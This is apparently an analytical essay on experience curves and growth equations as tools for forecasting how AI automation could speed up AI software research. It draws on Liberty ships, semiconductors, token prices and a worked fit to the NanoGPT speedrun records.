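Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War, became a classic example of learning by doing. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by workers and their organisations. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked this explanation against historical records from Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker had risen as the yard acquired more equipment per worker. Quality had also fallen, as measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew. Part of the apparent learning was therefore due to the additional equipment and the decline in quality.

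This draft covers a single yard and shows only that productivity rose along with equipment, not how much each piece of equipment contributed. But a later article by Thompson (2001) also found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning.

If yards always buy more cranes when orders rise, an experience curve that ignores cranes can still predict costs well. The curve will fail if yards add workers but not cranes. AI agents could create this situation in research, since they multiply the labour without adding the chips that experiments run on. The finding on quality also has a parallel in AI, where a company can cut the computation needed to reach a certain test score by making a model that is worse at everything the test leaves out.

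Some technologies improve before anyone makes them commercially. Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 such science-based technologies in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*. Funk explains in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of the rapid gains. An experience curve based on commercial output cannot describe these gains, because the output was zero. A curve based on research effort could still hold, because researchers were working on the technologies throughout. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their study does not show how often research succeeds without production.

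Research may also explain some of the learning that analysts attribute to production. According to Lafond and colleagues, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that in the chemical industry, costs were most closely connected to production experience for products on which the company had run specific research projects. A company that makes a product in large quantities has more to gain from research that makes it cheaper. Cumulative production would then predict costs partly because it predicts where companies do research.

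### How trial and error produces an experience curve

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, proposed a mechanism that connects production with research more directly. People in a factory search at random for better techniques among a fixed population of possibilities, and keep the best one they have found. In its simplest form, the search works like this:

1. Start with a technique that costs 100 per unit.
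2. Try another technique at random, whose cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.
3. Switch to the new technique if it is cheaper, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat.

After t trials, the factory is using the cheapest of t random draws. Measure cost as a fraction of the starting cost, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The probability that one draw costs more than x is 1 − x, and the probability that all t draws do is (1 − x)^t. Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives the average cost of the best draw:

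average cost after t trials = 1 / (1 + t)

The average cost is 50 after one trial, 25 after three, 12.5 after seven and 1 after 99. Once there have been many trials, doubling their number halves the cost, which is an experience curve with a learning rate of 50%.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives an intuitive explanation of why costs fall as a power law of the number of trials. Each successful trial halves the cost on average, however low it already is, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. On a scale from 0 to 100, half of all new techniques are cheaper than a cost of 50, but only one in a hundred is cheaper than a cost of 1. Of the first thousand trials, only seven or eight on average will improve on everything before them. The cost therefore falls by a constant average percentage at ever longer intervals, which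 produces the power law.

In reality, very cheap techniques are probably much rarer than expensive ones. After many trials, the rate of improvement depends only on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly techniques become scarce close to the lowest possible cost. Suppose that the probability of drawing a cost below x is proportional to x^γ for small x, where a higher γ means that cheap techniques are scarcer. After t trials, the best cost so far will be around the level that only one draw in t would beat. At that level x^γ is proportional to 1/t, so

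cost ∝ t^(−1/γ)

This is the experience curve, with b = 1/γ and trials in place of units. If γ is 1, the learning rate is 50%, as before. If γ is 3, each halving of the cost makes the next success eight times rarer. Then b is one third and the learning rate is about 21%, close to the 20% of the aircraft makers' "Eighty Per Cent Curve". The rest of the distribution affects the start of the curve but not its eventual slope.

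Muth's theory also explains some ways real data depart from a smooth curve. Improvement can start slowly, come at irregular intervals, and stop when little is left to find in the fixed population.

A real product has many parts, and changing one often means changing others. McNerney and colleagues add this to the model. In each trial, an engineer picks a part at random and draws new costs for it and for the other parts it affects. The engineer keeps the changes only if the combined cost of those parts falls. If every change affects d parts, counting the one the engineer picked, the exponent becomes

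b = 1 / (γ × d)

Progress is slower in a more interconnected design because several draws have to turn out well together. With γ = 1 and d = 3, the learning rate is again about 21%. If some parts are harder to improve than others, the hardest ones eventually make up most of the cost. Total cost can then stay flat for a long time and drop suddenly when someone improves one of those parts. A forecaster who fitted a curve during one of the flat periods would badly underestimate the long-run rate of improvement.

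In these models, improvement depends on the number of trials. Units produced are a good substitute for trials only if a factory tries new techniques at a steady rate per unit. Research consists largely of trials, so Muth's model is the closest link between the factory curve and AI research. If AI agents let a company run three times as many equally good experiments, its count of trials grows three times as fast. Each trial adds less if the agents keep testing versions of the same idea, and more if they are better than people at choosing what to try.

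Calendar time has no effect in the simple version of the model. The best of a thousand trials is the same whether a company runs them over ten years or all on one day. This holds only if no trial depends on the result of an earlier one. Researchers often need one result before they know what to try next, which limits how much they can do in parallel.

The assumption that the population of possibilities is fixed is also questionable. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this type leave out the exchange between science and technology. A scientific discovery can open up a better population, and the search then speeds up again. Jones (2022) models new ideas as combinations of existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ingredients, since each new ingredient can double it. Jones proves that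 this growth in the number of draws can sustain exponential economic growth even if extremely good ideas are very rare. The returns to research therefore depend on the tail of the distribution and on how fast new possibilities appear, neither of which researchers can observe in advance.

Muth's model produces the right curve, but this is only modest evidence that it describes what happens in factories or laboratories. Novikov (2026) shows in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that three different mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape. One involves no search. A learner masters each kind of situation by encountering it, and common situations come up early while rare ones take a long time to appear. If the frequencies of the situations follow a power law, so does the learner's progress.

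### Semiconductors

Computer chips are a useful test case because companies improved them both by gaining experience with each design and by developing new designs. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied the gains from experience, using quarterly data from individual firms on seven generations of DRAM memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Learning rates averaged 20%.

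The estimate for DRAM in the previous section was much higher, at 38%. It comes from a single curve for DRAM as a whole, so it also includes the savings from moving to new generations that store more data. Lafond and colleagues report that Irwin and Klenow found experience carrying over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven cases, though they found strong spillovers between firms, including firms in different countries. If companies learned little about making new chips from making old ones, much of the progress between generations must have come from something else, most likely research.

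Even the 20% may be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly firm data on DRAM, estimates less learning when it accounts for firms making several products at once. Learning was fastest early in a chip's life. The study also confirms that firms plan their production over time as an investment in lower future costs. This is another form of reverse causation, since a firm makes more chips now because it expects costs to fall.

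The best-known evidence on the research side is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that doubling the density of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In semiconductors, this productivity has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

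An experience curve with a constant exponent implies this fall in research productivity. Suppose transistor density doubles every two years, as in the usual statement of Moore's law. If the growth rate is steady while productivity falls by 6.8% a year, research effort must be growing by roughly 6.8% a year, which doubles it about every ten years. Cumulative effort then also doubles about every ten years. Density doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative effort, so the exponent stays at about 5. Each doubling of density takes more researchers than the last, just as each further 20% cut in the cost of an aircraft takes more units.

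A time trend describes the same history just as well as an experience curve. Density doubled every two years when the industry had few researchers, and still did when it had 18 times as many. Chip makers may also have hired however many researchers they needed to keep to that schedule, in which case the schedule determined the effort. But if the industry had suddenly tripled its yearly research effort, density would have grown about 2.6-fold in the next year under an experience curve with an exponent of 5, compared with the usual 1.4-fold under the time trend.

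A commenter on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model argued that a straight line over time would predict AI progress better than a model that adjusts for investment, at least until AI greatly accelerates research. To support this, the commenter fitted Moore's law to different measures of input up to 2010. Yearly spending, meaning the industry's revenue plus investment, fitted poorly. Cumulative investment fitted much better, and calendar years slightly better still. Shifting the investment figures by three years made no important difference.

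Another reader asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive one would break it. The commenter guessed that some steps, within the industry or in the rest of the world, must happen in sequence, so extra money cannot speed them up much. Someone else brought up extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique chip makers use to print the finest features on today's chips. Researchers demonstrated the basic approach in 1986, but manufacturers did not use it in mass production until about three decades later. This example shows that an important step can take a long time, but more money might still have shortened it.

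The commenter also suggested that several effects roughly cancel out. New improvements become harder to find, but better chips give engineers better tools for designing the next ones. This might also explain why, as a reader noticed in the plot, each doubling of cumulative investment seemed to bring more doublings of performance over time, when one would normally expect fewer. If such a balance keeps the line straight, a large enough change on one side could upset it, and the commenter accepted that a massive acceleration from AI would.

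This evidence is weak. An AI model, Claude, generated the original plot, and nobody in the discussion published a proper analysis of the data. Cumulative investment and calendar time both rise smoothly, so a slight difference in fit could easily come from errors in the early spending figures. The comparison also fits each line to the whole period up to 2010, so it can't show that a forecaster in 1990 would have done better with the calendar. That would require a hindcast using only the data available in 1990.

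The end date also matters. The commenter stopped at 2010 because the original form of Moore's law broke down around then, and expected cumulative investment to do better in later years. But the commenter thought this would happen only because companies invested less once progress had slowed, which is the reverse causation Nordhaus warned about.

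## Choosing what counts as output and as experience in AI research

An experience curve for aircraft relates the number of airplanes built to the labour or money each one took. AI research has no such obvious unit of output, so a forecaster has to choose how to measure both what research produces and the experience behind it. Different choices can give very different curves for the same history. A standard equation from growth economics helps by showing under what conditions research follows an experience curve and what kind of measures fit into one.

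### From a growth equation to an experience curve

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Researchers have since applied it to single technologies, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it. In the notation used here, it is

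growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

where A is software efficiency, E is research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra effort in the same year. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If β is 1, software that is twice as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort.

Suppose that λ is 1, so that twice the effort always brings twice the progress. The equation then turns into an experience curve in three steps:

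1. The growth rate is the rate of change of A divided by A. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × E.
2. The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides over time gives A^β = β × θ × C, where C is cumulative research effort.
3. Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives A = (β × θ × C)^(1/β).

The computation needed for a fixed result is proportional to 1/A, and therefore to C^(−1/β). This is Wright's law, with r = 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative effort quadruples efficiency if β is 0.5, but raises it by only 41% if β is 2. The second step assumes that C includes all the effort that produced the software's efficiency at the start of the records, and a wrong guess about that early effort changes the fitted exponent.

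Twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done in a year, because they duplicate each other's work and some of the work cannot be done in parallel. Economists represent this with a λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves's 2020 review of many estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Automated researchers may have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of them could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results.

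When λ is below 1, the three steps still work, but each year's effort enters the total as E^λ instead of E. With a λ of 0.5, ten researchers working for ten years contribute 10 × √10, or about 32 units, while a hundred researchers working the same total hours in one year contribute only √100, or 10 units. Predicting progress therefore requires knowing how the company spread its research hours over time, as well as the cumulative total.

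The returns to research become r = λ/β, which means that a steady 10% growth in effort eventually produces growth in efficiency of about r × 10%. This ratio can be estimated from a history of steady growth, but λ and β can't be estimated separately, and their separate values matter as soon as effort jumps. In the first section's example, effort and efficiency had both doubled every year until AI tripled the effort. With λ = 1 and β = 1, efficiency then rises 4-fold in the first year and 22-fold in three years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, r is still 1 and the earlier history is identical, but efficiency rises only 2.9-fold in the first year and 17-fold in three. In both cases efficiency eventually settles at three times its old path, so a lower λ with the same r delays the gains from automation without reducing their final size.

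Nobody knows λ for AI research with much confidence. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, which give an r of 1.25, but it uses a λ of 0.14 to calculate the constant θ. Tripling effort would speed up research by 55% with the higher λ and by 17% with the lower one.

The curve also changes when β is close to 0. At 0, better software is no harder to improve than worse software, and 1/β is infinite. With a λ of 1, efficiency then grows exponentially with cumulative effort. If the first 100 units of effort double it, so does every later 100. The company in the example adds 700 units in three years without AI, which would double efficiency seven times, a 128-fold gain. With AI it adds 2,100 units, a gain of about two-million-fold. The company's history rules out a β of 0, because its effort kept growing while its rate of progress stayed the same.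 Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in semiconductors and other fields, which is evidence that β is above 0. But even a β of 0.1 gives an r of 10, so when β is small, a small error in estimating it changes the forecast greatly.

If λ and β are both 0, effort and past progress drop out of the equation and efficiency grows at the constant rate θ, which is the time trend. A forecaster therefore has reason to rely on an experience curve only if it fits the data better than λ = 0. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort improves on λ = 0 by a statistically significant margin. The data may be poor or the measure may be wrong, and a forecaster cannot tell which from the fit alone. Forethought, which relies on the same power law for AI, acknowledges that the pattern may be an artefact.

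### Measures of output

Erdil and colleagues' rule is to choose A so that exponential growth in effort eventually leads to exponential growth in A. If a score rises by a steady number of points instead, the forecaster should use the exponential of the score. A percentage on a test is unsuitable in either form because it cannot go above 100.

The computation needed to reach a fixed loss suits the equation well. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half halvings, or one every nine months. A power law makes sense here because every halving means the same thing, that half as much training gives the same result.

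However, the gain depends on the size of the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending this trend to 10^23 operations, about the scale of leading models in the study's data, gives a factor of more than 20,000, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

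A company can therefore raise its measured efficiency by training larger models with methods it already has. Anyone who fits an experience curve to those measurements would mistake the gain for the result of research. Measuring at a fixed small scale, such as the scale needed to reach GPT-2's loss, avoids this mistake but misses improvements that only help large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the same study of 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models.

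Measuring training computation can also miss part of the work. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the larger model's training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. If a later developer uses distillation and an earlier one did not, comparing their training computation exaggerates software progress.

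These problems, along with the secrecy of AI companies, make estimates for leading models very uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some comparisons can't sensibly be extrapolated. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give an absurd 244-million-fold gain (5^12). Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

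The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks into one score. A point on this scale is not a percentage, and a model with a score of 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of training computation rises by 1, and assume that software efficiency has the same effect:

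ECI = constant + 6.5 × ln(training computation × A)

Doubling effective compute then adds 4.5 points, and one point corresponds to about 17% more effective compute. A power law between raw ECI and research effort would make no sense, because its exponent would depend on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If A follows an experience curve, ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of cumulative effort, by 4.5 × r points per doubling of effort. This holds only if training compute stays constant. Otherwise, the forecaster has to subtract its contribution first, which requires knowing each model's training compute. The formula also assumes that software improvements help models of every size equally, which the LSTM experiments contradict.

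A single score can also hide uneven progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall ECI, 166, but the model scored 164 on software engineering, below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research may care more about the software engineering score than the overall one.

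Task time horizons have a more intuitive unit. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Two hours is twice as long as one, so the horizon can follow a power law. Epoch AI treats the logarithm of the horizon, like ECI, as roughly linear in the logarithm of training computation. The horizon therefore also reflects both software and computation.

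A power law in time horizons also assumes that going from one month to two takes as many doublings of effort as going from one hour to two. This could easily be wrong, because someone who can manage a six-month project may need few new skills to manage a twelve-month one. The horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable jump in research. The commenter from the Moore's law discussion suspects that the time horizon resembles a chip's clock speed more than its number of transistors. Clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept growing, so an experience curve fitted to one would have been a poor guide to the other.

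### Measures of experience

Researcher hours are the traditional measure of effort, but even before automation, the forecaster has to decide whose hours to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that for computer chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing. If efficiency triples every year while the narrow group triples and the broad group doubles, r is 1 for the narrow group and 1.6 for the broad one.

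Sometimes no count is good enough. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but gave up because the fall depended on research into power stations, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to build a series covering all of it. AI software poses a similar problem because it draws on outside ideas that are hard to count.

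Public headcounts for AI companies usually include all employees, even sales staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' headcounts grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Once AI does much of the research, even a perfect count of human hours becomes misleading. If a company keeps the same staff and AI triples what they get done, progress speeds up with no increase in measured effort. An analyst would wrongly conclude that improvements had become easier to find, and would build that assumption into the forecast.

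One advantage of measuring experiment computation is that AI companies need it whether people or AI systems design the experiments. It is also a large part of what they buy. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models. But the amount of computation does not show how well researchers use it. Forethought expects automated researchers to find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas, and stop a run once they have the answer, all of which would produce more progress from the same number of operations.

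The value of an operation also changes as software improves. Better software lets researchers repeat an old experiment with less computation, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. But researchers may need larger experiments as the models they want to improve grow. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments need more computation as training runs grow.

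AI labour is the input that has grown most suddenly and the one outsiders know least about. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running models for their own research. They quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders cannot work out from this how large the share was at the start or end.

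The simplest unit of AI labour is the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. But a token from a better model is worth more. Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI labour as

effective AI labour = tokens × exp(γ × ECI)

and put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on older studies. (They write the quantity of AI labour in terms of computation, for which tokens stand in here.) One ECI point is then worth as much as 16–35% more tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 8 points above Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, so one of its tokens would count for between 3 and 11 of Kimi's. This range is wide enough to change any fitted curve. The adjustment also puts ECI on both sides when ECI is the output measure, so the curve may fit well partly because the forecaster is comparing ECI with itself.

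A forecaster can add up people, chips and AI labour in dollars. However, a dollar buys much more computation than it did a few years ago, while researchers' wages have not fallen similarly. The forecaster therefore has to divide spending by a price index, and no existing index fits AI research. Very rapid hiring can also push up salaries, and the last person hired may be less productive than the average one, so twice the spending buys less than twice the research.

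Cunningham and colleagues avoid a price index by averaging the growth of the inputs themselves, weighted by their shares of spending:

growth of effort = share of researchers × their growth + share of experiment computation × its growth + share of AI labour × its growth

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly multiple. Suppose that in one year a company's researchers double, its experiment computation triples and its AI labour grows 100-fold. If AI labour takes 1% of spending and the company spends twice as much of the rest on experiments as on researchers, total effort grows 2.7-fold. If AI labour takes 10%, effort grows 3.8-fold. Because companies do not publish these shares, Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year, which is roughly how fast both staff and chips grew before coding agents became widely used.

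The weights are correct only if each company divides its budget so that an extra dollar produces the same amount of progress wherever the company spends it. The weights also change as the inputs change, because each additional agent contributes less if the number of agents grows while experiment computation stays the same. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu got inconclusive results when they tried to measure how well labour can replace experiment computation in AI research.

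A count of models trained comes closest to the trials in Muth's search model, but training runs differ too much in size to be counted equally. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5 and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Each would count as one model, though GPT-4.5 took 115 times as much computation. Public lists also leave out most experiments, and agents could inflate even a complete list by launching thousands of small runs that test nearly the same idea.

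### Token prices as an experience curve

Tokens served to customers are the AI industry's closest equivalent to airplanes built. Companies publish token prices, and some also publish how many tokens they process. A participant in the Moore's law discussion suggested that the cost of a token might fall with the number served. One could draw such a curve from the available figures.

Customers who connect directly to Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 10 billion in the fourth, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion a year after the first figure, a 4.6-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token use grew about tenfold in a year, both across all of Google's products and across all providers. If growth is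 steady, the cumulative number of tokens doubles 2.2 times a year at the 4.6-fold rate and 3.3 times at the tenfold rate.

Du has collected prices, given here per million tokens of input. OpenAI charged $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for the much better Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. OpenAI's price fell from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Du also divides models into economy, mid-range and flagship tiers and fits a time trend to each. As with solar panels, dividing halvings of price by doublings of tokens gives b, and so a learning rate:

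| Price series | Halvings of price per year | Learning rate if tokens grow 4.6-fold a year | Learning rate if tokens grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0 | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 | 1.9 | 45% | 32% |
| Economy tier | 0.9 | 25% | 17% |
| Mid-range tier | 0.6 | 18% | 13% |
| Flagship tier | 0.3 | 8% | 6% |

The range from 6% to 46% is much too wide to be useful, although some of these rates resemble those found in industry, and the economy tier's is close to the 20% of solar panels. The calculation also combines token growth from 2025 and 2026 with prices mostly from earlier years. Du's time trends fit loosely, explaining 31% of the variation in the mid-range tier and only 3% in the flagship tier. Some of the differences between tiers arise because Du defines the tiers partly by price. A model that costs less than $5 no longer counts as a flagship,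 so average flagship prices cannot fall very far.

Prices can fall without any research, so better data would not turn this into a curve for research. In Epoch AI's model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, the chips spend about 0.87 seconds loading Kimi's weights for each group of requests, however many users are in the group. With 100 users at a time, the rack can in theory produce about 109,000 tokens a second, and with 870 users, about 667,000. The cost per token falls to a sixth because more users share the same model and chips. This saving runs out beyond about 870 users.

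Profit margins can change even faster than costs. OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du takes this as evidence that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. Du also finds a break in the price data in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with an earlier cheap model and price competition intensified. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges as gross margin, while Kimi's developer sells at close to cost. A company that gave up a 50% margin would halve its price even if experience had not lowered its costs.

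Differences in model size complicate price comparisons between products. Kimi K2.6 is priced at $4 per million output tokens, 7.5 times less than GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI's guess about margins is right, the difference in cost is less than fourfold, and Epoch AI infers that Kimi is a significantly smaller model. Some savings of this kind come from research. DeepSeek's design uses 37 billion of its model's 671 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation about 18-fold. Prices alone are not enough to distinguish such an advance from a company's decision to sell a smaller, weaker model.

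The evidence is mixed on how much better hardware has lowered costs. Du attributes almost none of the fall to better chips and slightly more than 100% of it to a productivity residual, meaning whatever the measured inputs don't explain. Du credits this residual to software and model design, but lower profit margins could also be part of it. Forethought, using different prices, thinks software caused most of the fall but that hardware and margins also contributed.

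Faster research can also leave the price unchanged. A company that finds a better training method can use it to build a more capable model and charge the same amount per token. Customers get more for their money, but the price curve stays flat, so a forecaster watching flagship prices could completely miss an acceleration in research. Reasoning models make this problem worse because they may use many more tokens to answer the same question.

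Tokens served are no better as a measure of research experience. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's totals mainly reflect computing effort rather than how much people use its products. The count rises when customers submit longer documents or when Google adds AI summaries to more searches, but its researchers don't learn how to train a better model from either. Customers also use more tokens when prices fall, the reverse causation Nordhaus warned about.

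Token prices are more useful for converting a company's spending on AI labour into an amount of work, as long as the forecaster also adjusts for the quality of the model.

### Choosing a pair

Software efficiency at a stated model size is the most suitable output for forecasting how automation will affect research, and the most suitable measure of experience is the combined total of researchers, experiment computation and AI labour. Outsiders don't know how to weight these three inputs, so they should try several sets of weights and report how much the forecast changes. A forecaster who expects effort to jump should also try values of λ below 1, because they may all fit past data equally well.

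| Choice | Consequence for the curve |
|---|---|
| Computation for a fixed loss | Suits a power law, but misses new abilities and gains limited to larger models |
| ECI | Needs the exponential of the score, with the effect of training computation removed |
| Task time horizon | Suits a power law only if every doubling is equally hard, and also includes training computation |
| Price per token | Mixes research with scale, hardware, margins and model size |
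| Researcher hours | Makes research seem to get easier when AI adds labour |
| Experiment computation | Misses better choice and design of experiments |
| AI labour in tokens | Needs an adjustment for model quality, which may bring the output into the input |
| AI labour in dollars | Needs a price index that nobody has yet built |
| Models trained | Gives a tiny experiment the same weight as a huge training run |
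| Tokens served | Follows customer demand instead of research |

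## A worked fit on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its goal has stayed the same since May 2024, and contestants publish the code behind every record, so it offers a much cleaner history of research than any AI company does. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and trains on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A run ends when the model's loss on text it has not trained on reaches 3.28. Contestants may change the model's structure, the training method and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

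Because the chips and the target loss are fixed, halving the training time doubles software efficiency at this one model size. The record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, a 31-fold gain in under two years. In April 2026 METR used an AI model to sort the ideas behind the 77 records by origin. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it another 1.6 times faster.

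Most of the borrowing came early. Among the first 20 records, METR counts only one invention, an optimizer called Muon, which developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted. (An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.) About a third of the records after the first 20 used new inventions. Record 12, a typical example of borrowing, made training 30% faster, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released piece of software. The engineers who wrote FlexAttention had done most of the work, but their hours do not count as effort in the contest.

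### Estimating the hours

An experience curve also needs the effort behind each record, which contestants did not log. In July 2026 METR estimated it as follows:

1. Researchers interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. The contestants recalled about 140 hours of work for a combined gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%.
2. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussions and logs for each record and estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed. Its instructions warned that a solution looks easier to find in hindsight. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%.
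3. On the six records from the interviews, the contestants' total was 1.58 times the judge's. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 1.58.

The estimate came to about 1,650 hours for the 82 records up to April 2026, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, and the 95% range for the correction factor alone is 1.07 to 2.62.

The judge's estimates for individual records were also poor. One contestant remembered spending 40 hours on record 46, including a lot of reading, but the judge estimated about 7 from the small code change. Across all records, the estimates had almost no correlation with the size of the gain or the record's place in the sequence. They typically varied by 8 hours either way, but variation unrelated to gain or sequence averages out in a running total. METR's cumulative hours are therefore close to the number of records multiplied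 by about 20 hours.

METR's total leaves out the roughly 500 hours that one contestant estimated spending over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the two contestants reported for an average record. The total also leaves out people who tried but never set a record. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup, since this suggests there is no large group of uncounted people.

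### Three curves from one history

The cost of progress rose sharply around record 19, in January 2025, after about 330 hours. Before then, each 1% gain cost roughly $200, or a little over an hour of work. Since then, each has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours, and that cost has not visibly risen. The early gains cost less because other people had already done the research. According to the judge's estimates, imported ideas took about 2 hours per 1% gain, and invented ones took roughly eight times as long.

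METR's totals are enough to calculate an experience curve for the later period, though METR did not fit one. Training time fell by 57% after the first 330 hours, so efficiency rose 2.3-fold, or 1.22 doublings. Counting from the start of the contest, cumulative effort grew from 330 to 1,650 hours, or 2.32 doublings. Dividing 1.22 by 2.32 gives an r of about 0.5. The correction factor cancels because it multiplies both totals.

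But the contestants built on earlier research. Suppose that research had taken 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. Cumulative effort then grew from 10,330 to 11,650 hours, an increase of only 13%, or 0.17 doublings. The gain in efficiency is the same, so r is now about 7.

With S hours of earlier research, the formula is

r = log(2.33) / log((S + 1,650) / (S + 330))

and r can take any value above 0.5, depending on S.

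METR reads the same data in a third way. If every 1% costs 16 hours, however fast training already is, then

efficiency = starting efficiency × e^(hours / 1,600)

This is exponential in effort, not a power law. Efficiency doubles about every 1,100 hours, which corresponds to a β of about 0 in the growth equation from the previous section. METR infers this from the cost of each 1% gain, which stayed about the same while efficiency roughly doubled. The power law approaches this exponential as S increases, because each new hour adds almost the same small percentage to the total.

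The table shows what each reading implies about the effort progress required between January 2025 and April 2026, and what each predicts if contestants put in as many hours again, or ten times as many.

| Earlier research counted | r | Hours per 1% gain, start and end of period | Gain from another 1,320 hours | Gain from another 13,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6, then 31 | 1.4× | 3.2× |
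| 1,000 hours | 1.2 | 11, then 22 | 1.6× | 9× |
| 10,000 hours | 7 | 15, then 17 | 2.1× | 200× |
| No limit (constant cost) | None | 16, then 16 | 2.3× | 4,600× |

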